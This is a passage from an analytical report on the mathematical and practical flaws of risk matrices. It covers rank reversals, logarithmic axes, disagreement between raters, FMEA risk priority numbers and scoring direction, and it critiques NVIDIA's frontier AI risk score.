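
With z set to 0.75 and the boundary between low and high at 0.5 on both axes, three of the possible hazards look like this:

| Severity | Frequency | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.065 | Medium |

The Low hazard has more than twice the expected harm of either Medium one. The matrix gives the wrong order for any two hazards on this line with different ratings, because every Low hazard has a risk of more than 0.125 and every Medium one has a risk of less than 0.125. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless" because a coin toss would be right half the time.

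A perfect straight line is an extreme assumption, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect some negative correlation in many, if not most, of the situations where people use risk matrices, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

A test of the problem used Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood. The severity of an infection and its prevalence among donors had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. HIV was very severe but affected about one donor in a million, while the much milder Epstein-Barr virus was present in 90% of donors. Even so, the matrix did not reverse the order of the Low and Medium infections. Epstein-Barr virus, rated Medium, had a calculated risk of 90, compared with 3 for TT virus, rated Low.

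To find a reversal, the researchers had to invent four more infections, using a curve fitted to the real ones. One of these had a frequency of 0.005 and a severity of 100, which gives a risk of 0.5. The matrix rated it Medium, above TT virus, although TT virus has six times the risk. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical effect in this case, and that matrix ratings should inform decisions but not determine them. Twelve infections is a small sample, and the severity scores were rough judgments, but the study shows that a strong negative correlation isn't enough to make a matrix worse than chance.

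### A practitioner's reply

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, defends matrices against Cox and other critics, arguing that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 matrix in practice and that the critics pick badly designed examples. Talbot also points out that Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and with careful explanations, not abandoning them.

These points are fair, but two of Talbot's other arguments are weaker. One is that negative correlation is a problem for every method of risk assessment. It doesn't affect someone who multiplies probability by severity for each hazard, because that calculation is the same whether or not the hazards are correlated. The other is that the matrix doesn't determine decisions about resources, because the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, puts them in a later evaluation step. This is true in organisations that evaluate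 each hazard again, but if a company's policy is that red means "mitigation required", the decision is made as soon as a hazard is rated red.

### Logarithmic axes

Cox's theorem assumes that the axes start at zero, whereas many safety matrices have logarithmic axes, which never reach zero. Taking logarithms turns the equal-risk curve into a straight line:

log(probability) + log(severity) = log(n)

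On a matrix with factor-of-10 bands on both axes, this line runs diagonally from one cell to the next, so all the cells on one diagonal cover the same range of expected harm. Here are the expected deaths per year in each cell of a small matrix of this kind:

| Yearly probability | 1–10 deaths | 10–100 deaths | 100–1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 | 0.1–10 | 1–100 | 10–1,000 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0.01–1 | 0.1–10 | 1–100 |
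| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.001–0.1 | 0.01–1 | 0.1–10 |

The ranges on neighbouring diagonals overlap, so reversals between them are still possible. A 0.9% chance of 90 deaths, in the bottom row, has an expected harm of 0.81 deaths, while an 11% chance of two deaths, on the next diagonal up, has an expected harm of only 0.22. In a reversal, the expected harms can differ by almost a factor of ten. If hazards are spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale, two hazards on neighbouring diagonals are in the wrong order about one time in 24.

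Reversals cannot occur between diagonals that are two apart, because one range ends where the other begins. A single diagonal of yellow cells is therefore enough to keep every red risk larger than every green one. In this example, the cells for 0.1–10 deaths would be yellow, those above them red, and those below them green.

Cox's first lemma still holds on this grid, since the equal-risk line slopes downwards, but the second does not. If the matrix had another column for 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, its bottom cell would cover 1 to 100 expected deaths and could safely be red, because the bottom row stops at 1 in 1,000 instead of continuing to zero. Many real matrices lose this advantage by leaving the lowest category open, as the Department of Defense does with "improbable". A matrix with a red or yellow cell in the bottom row needs a lower limit for that row.

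Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic axes because they better distinguish hazards that differ greatly in size. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* also uses them, with factor-of-10 bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating likelihood and severity in bands, such as factors of 10, because AI has too little history to support precise probabilities. Logarithmic axes are the better choice for ranking hazards, but people often misread them, so the limits of each band should be printed on the matrix.

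### Drawing the boundary without cells

A continuous diagram, on which each hazard is a point, can also replace the cells altogether. The acceptance boundary can then follow an equal-risk line exactly, which removes the reversals that come from the grid. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, report that Nijs Jan Duijm recommended such a diagram in 2015, along with logarithmic scales and a colouring in which the rating always rises with severity and likelihood.

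A point suggests more precision than most estimates have, so Duijm proposes drawing a box around it to show the range of plausible values. If a hazard's box lies entirely below the boundary, the team can accept the risk with some confidence. If the box crosses the boundary, the estimate is too rough to show whether the risk is acceptable, and the diagram makes this clear. In a matrix, the assessor would still have to pick a cell, and nobody reading the rating later could tell that it was a close call.

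However, a continuous diagram needs a numeric estimate for each hazard, and people use matrices mainly to avoid such estimates. A team that can draw the box could also compare its range directly with a numeric limit.

### Extra weight for catastrophes

Cox's analysis also assumes that risk means expected harm. Many people think a possible disaster is worse than its expected harm suggests, and HSE's separate criterion for large accidents reflects a similar view.

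There are good reasons for this. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals or bankrupt a company that could have coped with many small accidents, and some losses leave nobody to recover or learn from them. The main argument against it is that a death is just as bad for the victim whether one person dies or a thousand do, so diverting money from preventing common accidents may lead to more deaths overall.

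Some of the disagreement goes away if the severity rating includes all the consequences. If an explosion would kill 100 people and the resulting loss of the local hospital would kill another 50, the explosion's severity is 150 deaths, and the second group needs no special weight. The remaining question is whether 150 deaths in one accident are worse than 150 deaths in separate ones.

Wall argues that colours are meaningless as a measure of risk unless they reflect the decision-maker's preferences. Such preferences could give catastrophes extra weight, but the ones Wall uses give them less than proportional weight. They come from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on how people choose under risk, and they weight a loss by its size raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.8. With a power of 0.7, a loss 1,000 times as large counts as only about 126 times as bad. A matrix based on these preferences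 would therefore be more lenient towards catastrophes than one based on expected harm. People may often choose this way, but that is a poor reason for a safety regulator to do the same.

Anyone who does want extra caution can choose a power above 1:

weighted risk = probability × severity^a

When a is 1, this is ordinary expected harm. Suppose a company accepts a yearly probability of up to 1 in 1,000 for an accident that kills ten people. The highest probabilities it could accept for larger accidents would be:

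| Deaths | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

On a matrix with factor-of-10 bands, the boundary drops one row per column when a is 1 and two rows per column when a is 2. Goerlandt and Reniers list several published methods for adjusting ratings to a decision maker's attitude in this way.

Cox's first lemma still applies with a weight of this kind. The proof only requires the equal-risk curve to slope downwards, which it still does, so red and green cells can't share an edge. But the weight can justify a rating that looks like a reversal under expected harm. For example, it could explain why the Army rates a catastrophe that "almost never" happens as yellow, though not why it gives the same colour to a negligible harm that is "almost certain".

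A deliberate weight and a colouring mistake look the same on a finished matrix, so the designer should write down the value of *a*.

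## Rating a hazard and checking the rating

Once a company has set its acceptance boundary, assessors can place hazards in cells. The rating depends on several choices that a matrix often leaves open, such as which possible outcome to rate. Two assessors who choose differently can reach different ratings even if they agree on the facts.

### One hazard in six cells

Suppose a warehouse has a raised storage platform with an open edge, and someone falls off it about once every four years. Of every 100 falls, 70 cause an injury that keeps the person off work for a few days, 2 are fatal and 28 cause only bruises. A guardrail would prevent 95% of the falls.

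The assessor has to decide whether to rate the most likely outcome or the worst credible one, whether to count the guardrail, and what period to cover. Here are the results with the Department of Defense's example probabilities and matrix:

| Outcome | Guardrail | Over one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury costing a few days' work | No | 16%: frequent, Serious | 83%: frequent, Serious |
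| Death | No | 0.5%: occasional, High | 4.9%: probable, High |
| Injury costing a few days' work | Yes | 0.9%: occasional, Medium | 8.4%: probable, Serious |
| Death | Yes | 0.025%: remote, Serious | 0.25%: occasional, High |

The eight combinations fall in six different cells. With the guardrail in place, the platform can be rated Medium, Serious or High. If an assessor rated the risk of a death using a one-year period before the guardrail was installed and a ten-year period afterwards, the likelihood would be "occasional" and the risk High both times. The assessor might then conclude that the guardrail had achieved nothing.

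An assessor who rates a hazard by its most likely outcome leaves out the deaths it could cause, while one who rates it by the worst credible outcome leaves out the more common injuries. Someone also has to define "credible" by deciding how improbable an outcome must be before the assessor may ignore it.

A rater can also easily combine the severity of one outcome with the likelihood of another. With the guardrail, the yearly chance of any fall is about 1.2%, which is "probable". Pairing that with "catastrophic" gives High instead of Serious and overstates the chance of a death by a factor of 50.

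Assessors can avoid choosing a single outcome to rate by using overlapping severity categories, as Taggart and Wilke do for weather warnings. For the platform with its guardrail, the yearly ratings would include Medium for an injury that causes lost working days or worse, and Serious for a death. The higher rating, Serious, would count. This method takes more work but shows both kinds of harm.

The University of Greenwich's *Health and Safety Risk Matrix* asks for two ratings, one of the "inherent" risk before any safeguards and one of the "residual" risk that remains with them. Comparing the two shows how much depends on the safeguards and therefore how carefully someone should inspect them. The inherent risk can be hard to define, though, since a forklift truck without any safeguards would arguably have no brakes. The rating is clearer if the assessor names the safeguard being left out.

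### How far raters agree

People often disagree about ratings even when they assess the same hazard with the same matrix. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, had students use photographs to rate the risk at three public places with unprotected edges, where a fall could kill someone. The study found that assessors can give the same hazard very different ratings, even after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt attribute much of this variation to differences in beliefs and worldviews that assessors seldom state. The students had learned how to use a matrix but not how to judge likelihood or severity, so professionals might do better.

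The evidence on professionals isn't much more encouraging. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo gave 44 analysts the same information about six hazards in an airbag factory. Of these analysts, 28 had practical experience in workplace safety. The analysts rated each hazard with four methods, and 39 of them repeated the exercise five months later. Carvalho and Melo measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They treat anything below 0.6 as low.

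Agreement between analysts on the level of risk was below 0.3. Analysts agreed somewhat better with their own earlier ratings, at 0.2 to 0.6. Neither experience nor expertise made a relevant difference. Two of the four methods consistently produced more urgent ratings for the hazards.

The analysts agreed more about severity than about likelihood. For three of the hazards, agreement on severity was above 80% with the two simplest methods. Alpha can be low even when agreement is this high, because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most answers fall in one category. The alpha values may therefore somewhat understate how well the analysts agreed.

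*Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (2016), a study at a large European airline, found similar problems. Ten accident investigators assessed the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. In another part of the study, only 4 of 14 experienced pilots were reliable enough to use as experts.

One likely reason why experience helps so little is a lack of background data or feedback on outcomes. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that invalid probability judgments are common when experts lack either. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a safety manager could work for forty years without learning whether a probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

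### Avoiding the extreme categories

Some errors are systematic. For example, Krisper describes assessors' habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. If they never use the end categories, a 5×5 matrix effectively becomes 3×3.

The effect of avoiding the extreme categories depends on the matrix. The Department of Defense matrix gives "frequent" and "probable" hazards the same ratings, so choosing "probable" to avoid "frequent" doesn't change the rating. But an assessor who chooses "critical" to avoid "catastrophic" lowers an "occasional" hazard from High to Serious, which understates the risk. Choosing "remote" to avoid "improbable" overstates the risk of a catastrophic hazard by raising its rating from Medium to Serious.

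Clear definitions probably help. If "catastrophic" explicitly includes any death, an assessor can hardly avoid the category when a death is the expected harm. A company can also count how often its assessors use each category. If they rated 300 hazards and never chose the lowest likelihood, they may well have been avoiding it.

### Ratings from a workshop

Many companies rate risks in group workshops, which should help if each person knows something different. Harten, Meyer and Bellora-Bienengräber (2022), in *Talking about the likelihood of risks*, simulated such workshops on a computer. The simulated participants shared information in rounds and assessed the likelihood of a risk's worst credible impact. The researchers had defined the risk themselves, so they knew the correct likelihood, which is seldom possible in a real workshop.

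As discussions grew longer, the groups generally went from underestimating risks to overestimating them. More discussion therefore improved the ratings of high-likelihood risks and worsened those of low-likelihood ones. Giving priority to the participants who were most concerned about the risk produced the most accurate ratings. Ratings were correct more often when the leader decided, based on the leader's own view or the majority's, than when the group waited for a consensus.

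Real people may behave differently from simulated ones, so this is weak evidence about any particular workshop. But it gives some reason to doubt that discussing a rating until everyone agrees leads to the right cell.

### Scoring AI risks inside companies

Companies that use AI often rate its risks in the same way. Murphy and Matthews (2026) write in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that teams typically score likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, with only broad guidelines. Teams have an incentive to score low because a high rating can delay the launch or require more spending on safeguards. The executives who approve the launch may lack the technical knowledge to challenge the score.

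This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Murphy and Matthews rely largely on general research into judgment and organisations, along with examples of AI failures, such as a home-pricing algorithm that led to losses of $304 million at the property company Zillow. They don't report how anyone had rated these systems beforehand, so the examples can't show that subjective scoring was to blame.

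One proposal bases the scores on 64 observable factors, such as how sensitive the data are. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. For example, if a system has many users and its data are very sensitive and very valuable, the impact of a data leak is rated at least 4.

A reviewer can check these factors, which is an advantage over an unexplained rating of 4. But counting the factors gives each one the same weight, and adding factors to the list tends to push ratings up. Murphy and Matthews intend the rule only as a guideline and acknowledge that organisations still need to test the framework in practice.

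### How well people read a finished matrix

An accurate rating is of little use if people misread the matrix. Sutherland and colleagues studied this in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two invented flood risks and answered easy questions, such as which risk was more likely. They also answered 18 harder questions that required comparing risks on scales where each step multiplied the value by five.

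The first experiment randomly assigned 1,426 people to one of three matrix designs or to a short paragraph with the same kind of information.

| Format | Easy questions right, out of 8 | Harder questions right, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix with rectangular cells | 6.80 | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 6.71 | 7.20 |
| Matrix with larger cells for larger risks | 6.82 | 7.75 |
| Text | 6.48 | 7.21 |

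On the harder questions, only the group shown the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than the group shown text, by about half a question. All four groups got fewer than half of these questions right.

The second experiment had 1,273 participants and 12 versions. It compared the standard matrix, the matrix with growing cells and text, each with two sets of labels. The explanation of the categories was either in a separate key or built into the axes or the text. These are the average scores on the 18 harder questions:

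| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Separate | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | Separate | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference. People who saw labels from 1 to 625 averaged 10.39, compared with 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could almost read the answer off the new labels. But the advantage was still large when the researchers excluded those questions.

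The matrix format added little on the harder questions, where text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, almost as high as the best matrix. Both matrices scored higher than text when the researchers also counted the easy questions. Building the explanation into the format seemed to help with matrices but not with text, perhaps because it made the text's sentences long and dense.

*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, where the researchers worked, describes 11 correct answers out of 18 as "well over half". The other seven answers were wrong, even though the matrix had only one or two risks on it.

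The new labels had small drawbacks. People who saw them did slightly worse on the easy questions, and 42% of all participants preferred the labels 1 to 5, while 35% preferred the new ones. It's unclear how far the results apply to professionals. In the first experiment, the format made no difference for people who had used risk matrices before, but there may have been too few of them to detect an effect.

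Participants slightly preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood by the same number of steps, whichever format they saw. Neither experiment tested the effect of colour, such as whether people take a risk more seriously when its cell is red. Sutherland and colleagues recommend experiments on this because colours may affect judgments in unintended ways.

### Checking ratings against outcomes

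A rating can be wrong even if everyone agrees on it and reads it correctly. The best check is to compare many ratings with what happened, which requires categories with numeric limits. In Taggart and Wilke's example of a warning service for heavy rain, "unlikely" means below 10%, "possible" means 10 to 40%, "likely" means 40 to 70% and "very likely" means 70% or more.

Each rating then gets penalty points at the limits of 10%, 40% and 70%. If the forecaster put the probability above a limit *p* and the event didn't happen, the penalty is *p*. If the forecaster put it below *p* and the event did happen, the penalty is 1 − *p*. A lower total is better. Here is their example for Sydney, where 136 mm of rain fell:

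| Event | Rating | Did it happen? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 mm | Likely | Yes | 0.3, for staying below 70% |
| Over 150 mm | Possible | No | 0.1, for going above 10% |
| Over 200 mm | Possible | No | 0.1, for going above 10% |

The total is 0.5. A forecaster who called all three events "unlikely" would have scored 1.8, all of it for missing the first event.

Under these penalties, people do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the probability of an event is *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*) for rating it above the limit *p* and (1 − *p*)*q* for rating it below. The first penalty is smaller exactly when *q* is greater than *p*, so the best choice is the category that contains *q*. Someone who avoids extreme categories, or rates risks low to save trouble, will score worse on average.

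However, detecting such habits takes many outcomes. Taggart and Wilke simulated a million temperature forecasts by six invented forecasters, four of whom had the same information. Of these four, the one who followed the category limits had an average penalty of 0.0658, compared with 0.0689 for one who warned too readily and 0.0693 for one who warned too reluctantly. A difference of about 5% would be very hard to notice in a company with fifty hazards. Poor information was easier to detect, since a forecaster who knew only the seasonal pattern had an average penalty of 0.1882.

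A simpler way to check safety ratings is to count accidents across a whole category. Suppose a company rates 200 independent hazards as "remote", meaning each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident in a given year. If the ratings are right, the company should expect at most 0.2 accidents a year from all of them together, and the chance of three or more in one year is at most about 1 in 900. Three accidents in a year would therefore be strong evidence that some ratings were too low, although the count wouldn't show which ones.

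### Events that have never happened

This kind of check fails for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly probability of an explosion above 1 in 1,000 and another puts it below. Under Taggart and Wilke's rule, the first assessor gets a penalty of 0.001 for each year without an explosion, and the second gets none. The second would get a penalty of 0.999 if the explosion happened, but until then the lower rating has the better score, whether or not it is right.

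As with very rare aircraft failures, a record with no explosions is also weak evidence that the risk is within the limit. Even if the chance of an explosion were 1 in 100 a year, ten times the limit, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without one.

Assessors can sometimes check the steps that lead to a disaster instead. A company with forty platforms like the one above, all with guardrails, should have about one fall every two years. If four people fall in one year, the estimate for falls is almost certainly too low, and so is the estimate for deaths based on it, even if nobody has died. Assessors would still need other data to estimate the share of falls that kill someone.

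For a new technology, even the earlier steps may never have happened. The rating is then only as good as the reasoning behind it.

### Reasons, independent ratings and ranges

For this reason, assessors should write down why they chose each rating, including the outcome, the safeguards they counted, the period and the evidence. An entry for the platform might read: "We rated death from a fall within one year, with the guardrail in place. Falls occur once every four years without the guardrail, and we assume it prevents 95% of them." A reviewer who doubts the 95% can recalculate the rating, which would be impossible if the entry only read "remote, catastrophic".

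Each member of a group should also rate a hazard alone before the group discusses it, so that the first rating given or the manager's opinion doesn't influence everyone else. They can then compare their ratings, discuss the largest differences and rate the hazard again. Some differences will disappear once people realise that one of them rated a sprain and another a death. Others will probably remain, and the group should record them, because a forced consensus would hide the uncertainty from whoever has to accept the risk.

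Assessors should record a probability range as well as a matrix cell. One method is to ask each person for the lowest and highest realistic probabilities, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. If the range for a death on the platform is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500 a year, the likelihood could be "remote" or "occasional" and the rating Serious or High. A company that accepts Serious risks but not High ones can then collect more evidence, or treat the risk as High for now.

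All this takes time, and much of a matrix's appeal is its speed. A company could follow the full procedure only for hazards that might kill someone or that lie near the acceptance boundary, and write a single line for a hazard that every assessor independently rates as Low.

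## Combining ratings into scores and totals

Many companies number the categories of their risk matrix and combine the numbers into one score per hazard. Some then add up the scores for a whole system. Scores make hazards easy to sort, but the category numbers only indicate order, and this arithmetic treats them as amounts.

### Multiplying or adding the numbers

How much harm this arithmetic does depends on what the numbers stand for. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and each step up means ten times the probability or ten times the loss. Here are two hazards on those scales:

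| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss | Scores | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1,000 | 1 and 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 5 |

Hazard A has ten times the expected loss of hazard B, but the product of its scores is lower. Adding the scores ranks the two hazards correctly, because scores on this kind of scale behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probability by the loss. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel say they know of no mathematical theory that would justify multiplying the scores. They suspect that people do it to imitate the calculation of expected loss.

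Some arithmetic with category numbers is therefore reasonable. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, adds its scores for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 7 gives integrity level A, and a total of 10 gives level D. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. Adding the scores makes sense if one step on each scale changes the risk by about the same factor. If a step multiplied exposure by ten but only doubled severity, the sum would give severity too much weight.

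### The risk priority number

The best-known product of scores comes from failure mode and effects analysis. A team gives each possible failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × detection

Multiplying scores of 5, 3 and 6, for example, gives 90. The formula would be reasonable if the inputs were measured quantities rather than ranks, because the expected harm is the product of the harm, the probability of a failure and the probability that nobody catches it in time. Detection belongs in the calculation because it can make the harm less likely, although Krisper objects that detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe.

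The products run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different numbers can occur. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) gives 17 as an example of a number that cannot occur, because it is a prime number above 10. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, list the highest possible values as 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720, so neighbouring products can be 100 points apart or only 9. Other products turn up very often, with 24 combinations of scores giving 60 and another 24 giving 72.

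The gaps do little harm by themselves, since a ranking can skip numbers. The duplicates are more serious because they can give very different failures the same priority. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) compares two car defects that both score 360. One makes the car unsafe without warning, affects about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being caught during design (10 × 9 × 4). The other spoils the fit and finish, affects just as many vehicles and can't be caught during design (4 × 9 × 10). A score of 360 also seems moderate on a scale up to 1,000, although 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations score lower.

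A one-point mistake in a rating can also change the score by very different amounts. Shebl and colleagues describe two failures that both score 192, one from 3 × 8 × 8 and the other from 8 × 3 × 8, where the first number is severity. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first score but only 24 to the second.

The car industry has partly fixed this. Quality Digest (2020) describes an older rule under which a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever the product of its ratings. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, the newer handbook from AIAG, a US car industry association, and its German counterpart VDA replaces the product with "Action Priority" tables. These give the most weight to severity, then likelihood, then detection.

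Wheeler's alternative is to score each factor from 1 to 5 and write the three digits side by side, so that 5, 1 and 2 become 512. Sorting these codes requires no arithmetic, and each of the 125 combinations has its own code. But severity then overrides the other two factors. A failure coded 511 comes before one coded 455, even if the first almost never happens and the second happens constantly without anyone noticing. A company may want this for deaths, but it makes less sense at the bottom of the scale, where 211 comes before 155.

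### Scoring upwards or downwards

Some companies number their categories in the opposite direction, so that 1 is the most likely or most severe and the lowest product is the most urgent. Five of the 30 oil industry papers that Thomas and colleagues surveyed did this. The choice of direction can reverse which of two risks ranks as more urgent.

Their example comes from a drilling project and uses a matrix with six categories on each axis. Severe losses of drilling fluid have a 40% chance and would cost $1 million to $5 million. A blowout has a 5% chance and would cost more than $20 million.

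| Hazard | Upward scores | Product | Downward scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 5 × 4 | 20 | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Blowout | 2 × 6 | 12 | 5 × 1 | 5 |

With upward scores, the highest product comes first, so the team would deal with the fluid losses before the blowout. Downward scores would reverse that order, because the lowest product comes first, even though the hazards and category limits are the same.

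A little algebra explains the change. If the upward scores are *a* and *b*, the downward scores are 7 − *a* and 7 − *b*, and their product is:

(7 − a)(7 − b) = 49 − 7(a + b) + ab

When two hazards have the same sum, *a* + *b*, multiplying their scores ranks them differently depending on the direction of the scales. Upward scoring ranks the hazard with the larger *ab*, which has two middling scores, as riskier, while downward scoring does the same for the hazard with the smaller *ab*, which has one high score and one low one, as a rare disaster does. Adding the scores avoids this problem because reversing the scales turns a sum of 9 into 14 − 9 = 5 and leaves the order of the hazards unchanged.

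Downward scoring happens to give the better answer for the drilling project. With Thomas and colleagues' figures of $3 million for the fluid losses and $50 million for the blowout, the expected losses are $1.2 million and $2.5 million. But on the tenfold scales above, downward scoring would rank a certain loss of $1,000 (1 × 5 = 5) ahead of a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100,000 (2 × 3 = 6), which has ten times the expected loss.

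Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented these results in 2013, some practitioners replied that matrices are good communication tools despite their flaws. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify multiplying the scores, because a company can keep the matrix without doing so.

### Measuring the distortion

Scores can also give a wrong idea of how much two risks differ, even when they rank them correctly. In the drilling example, a blowout costs four times as much as a well-control problem, but its severity score is only 1.2 times as high (6 against 5). Thomas and colleagues measure this with the "lie factor", a term that Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, coined for misleading charts:

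lie factor = relative change in the quantity / relative change in the score

A lie factor of 1 means the scores are proportional to the quantity. Between the third and fourth cost categories, the midpoint rises 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, while the score rises 33%, from 3 to 4. The lie factor is 3.8 / 0.333, or 11.4.

Thomas and colleagues report average lie factors for nine papers, ranging from 1 on one paper's cost axis to 5,935 on another's probability axis. Yet they also write that none of the 30 papers gave enough information to calculate the measure, and JPT repeats this. They probably wrote this because the top cost categories had no upper limit, which would make the lie factor infinite. They left out the top category in their calculations, so the published figures for cost are, if anything, too low.

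Sums of scores can rank hazards quite well even when the lie factor is high, as on a tenfold scale numbered 1 to 5, where it is 9 for the first step and 36 for the last. Different labels can remove the distortion. On a scale where each level is five times the one before, the labels from 1 to 625 that Sutherland and colleagues tested would reduce the lie factor to 1.

### NVIDIA's risk score

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops AI models, has published a score that combines adding and multiplying. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define it as:

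risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other factors have three levels each:

| Factor | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easily detectable | Hard to detect | Latent fault |
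| Predictability | Localized | Uniform | Random |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The severity term is the sum of duration and speed of onset, and it leaves out how many people the hazard harms and how badly. The closest entry, "localized", counts towards predictability instead. Suppose two hazards both have a very low probability and come from latent faults that strike at random. In one, a robot arm suddenly kills a worker, which scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. In the other, a model helps someone start a pandemic. The deaths are permanent but the pandemic builds up gradually, so it scores 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 10, which is lower than the score for the robot arm. NVIDIA lists biological risks among the hazards of frontier models, so someone could well apply the formula to a case like the pandemic.

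Adding the two parts of severity also gives a sudden, transient harm and a gradual, permanent one the same severity score of 2.5.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. They give this hazard a score of 49, which cannot come from their own table. Each bracket can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, and these are the highest scores that result:

| Score | Frequency × severity × observability |
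|---|---|
| 64 | 4 × 4 × 4 |
| 48 | 4 × 4 × 3, 4 × 3 × 4 or 3 × 4 × 4 |
| 40 | 4 × 4 × 2.5 or 4 × 2.5 × 4 |
| 36 | 4 × 3 × 3, 3 × 4 × 3 or 3 × 3 × 4 |

No score falls between 48 and 64, so the example's score of 49 is impossible. The example is part of a template, so the 49 may just be a placeholder, and a score of 48 would hardly change the assessment. But a reader can't work out which ratings the 49 is based on.

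The same example starts with a score of 48 and drops to 5 after three controls: blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and watermarking its output. These controls can lower the score that far only if they cut the frequency from "high" to "very low", which is a lot to expect when people are actively trying to get around them.

NVIDIA uses a separate rating from 1 to 5, not this score, to determine who has to approve a model. That rating is based on the model's use, capabilities and autonomy.

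### The defence that scores are only relative

Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of each risk offers little insight because people perceive risks differently. They find the relative level across models and types of risk far more valuable. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* similarly treats the risk priority number as a measure of priority, not of risk. This is a fair answer to the objection that a score of 40 isn't twice as risky as a score of 20. But a relative comparison still has to get the order right, and the order can depend on arbitrarily chosen numbers.

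In NVIDIA's table, for example, a permanent, gradual harm gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for severity, and an intermittent, rapid one gets 1 + 1 = 2. If the middle level on each scale were worth 1.5 instead of 1, the levels would still be in the same order, but the second harm would get 3 and rank above the first. Simkin and colleagues give no reason for choosing 1.

If one hazard is worse than another on one factor and at least as bad on all the others, it will get the higher score under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. Likewise, a safeguard that lowers one rating and raises none will lower a hazard's score under any such numbering. The size of the reduction is much less reliable because it depends on the numbers chosen.

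*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of checking proton therapy, a cancer treatment, by adding up risk priority numbers. Experts scored 44 possible failures without any of these checks and then with each method. Checks based on the machine's log files cut the total by 40.3%, measurements by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues accept that arithmetic on ranks isn't strictly valid, and they present the percentages as comparisons with a common baseline, not as estimates of clinical risk.

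A common baseline helps, but the percentages still depend on how much the risk differs from one score to the next. Suppose two failures each score 5 for severity and 5 for detection, and their likelihood scores are 9 and 6. Method X lowers the 6 to 1, and method Y lowers the 9 to 7. The total falls from 375 to 250 with X and to 325 with Y, so X looks much better. But suppose that a likelihood score of 10 means certainty and each point below it divides the probability by ten. The two failures then have probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. Method X removes about 0.1% of the combined expected harm, and method Y removes about 99%.

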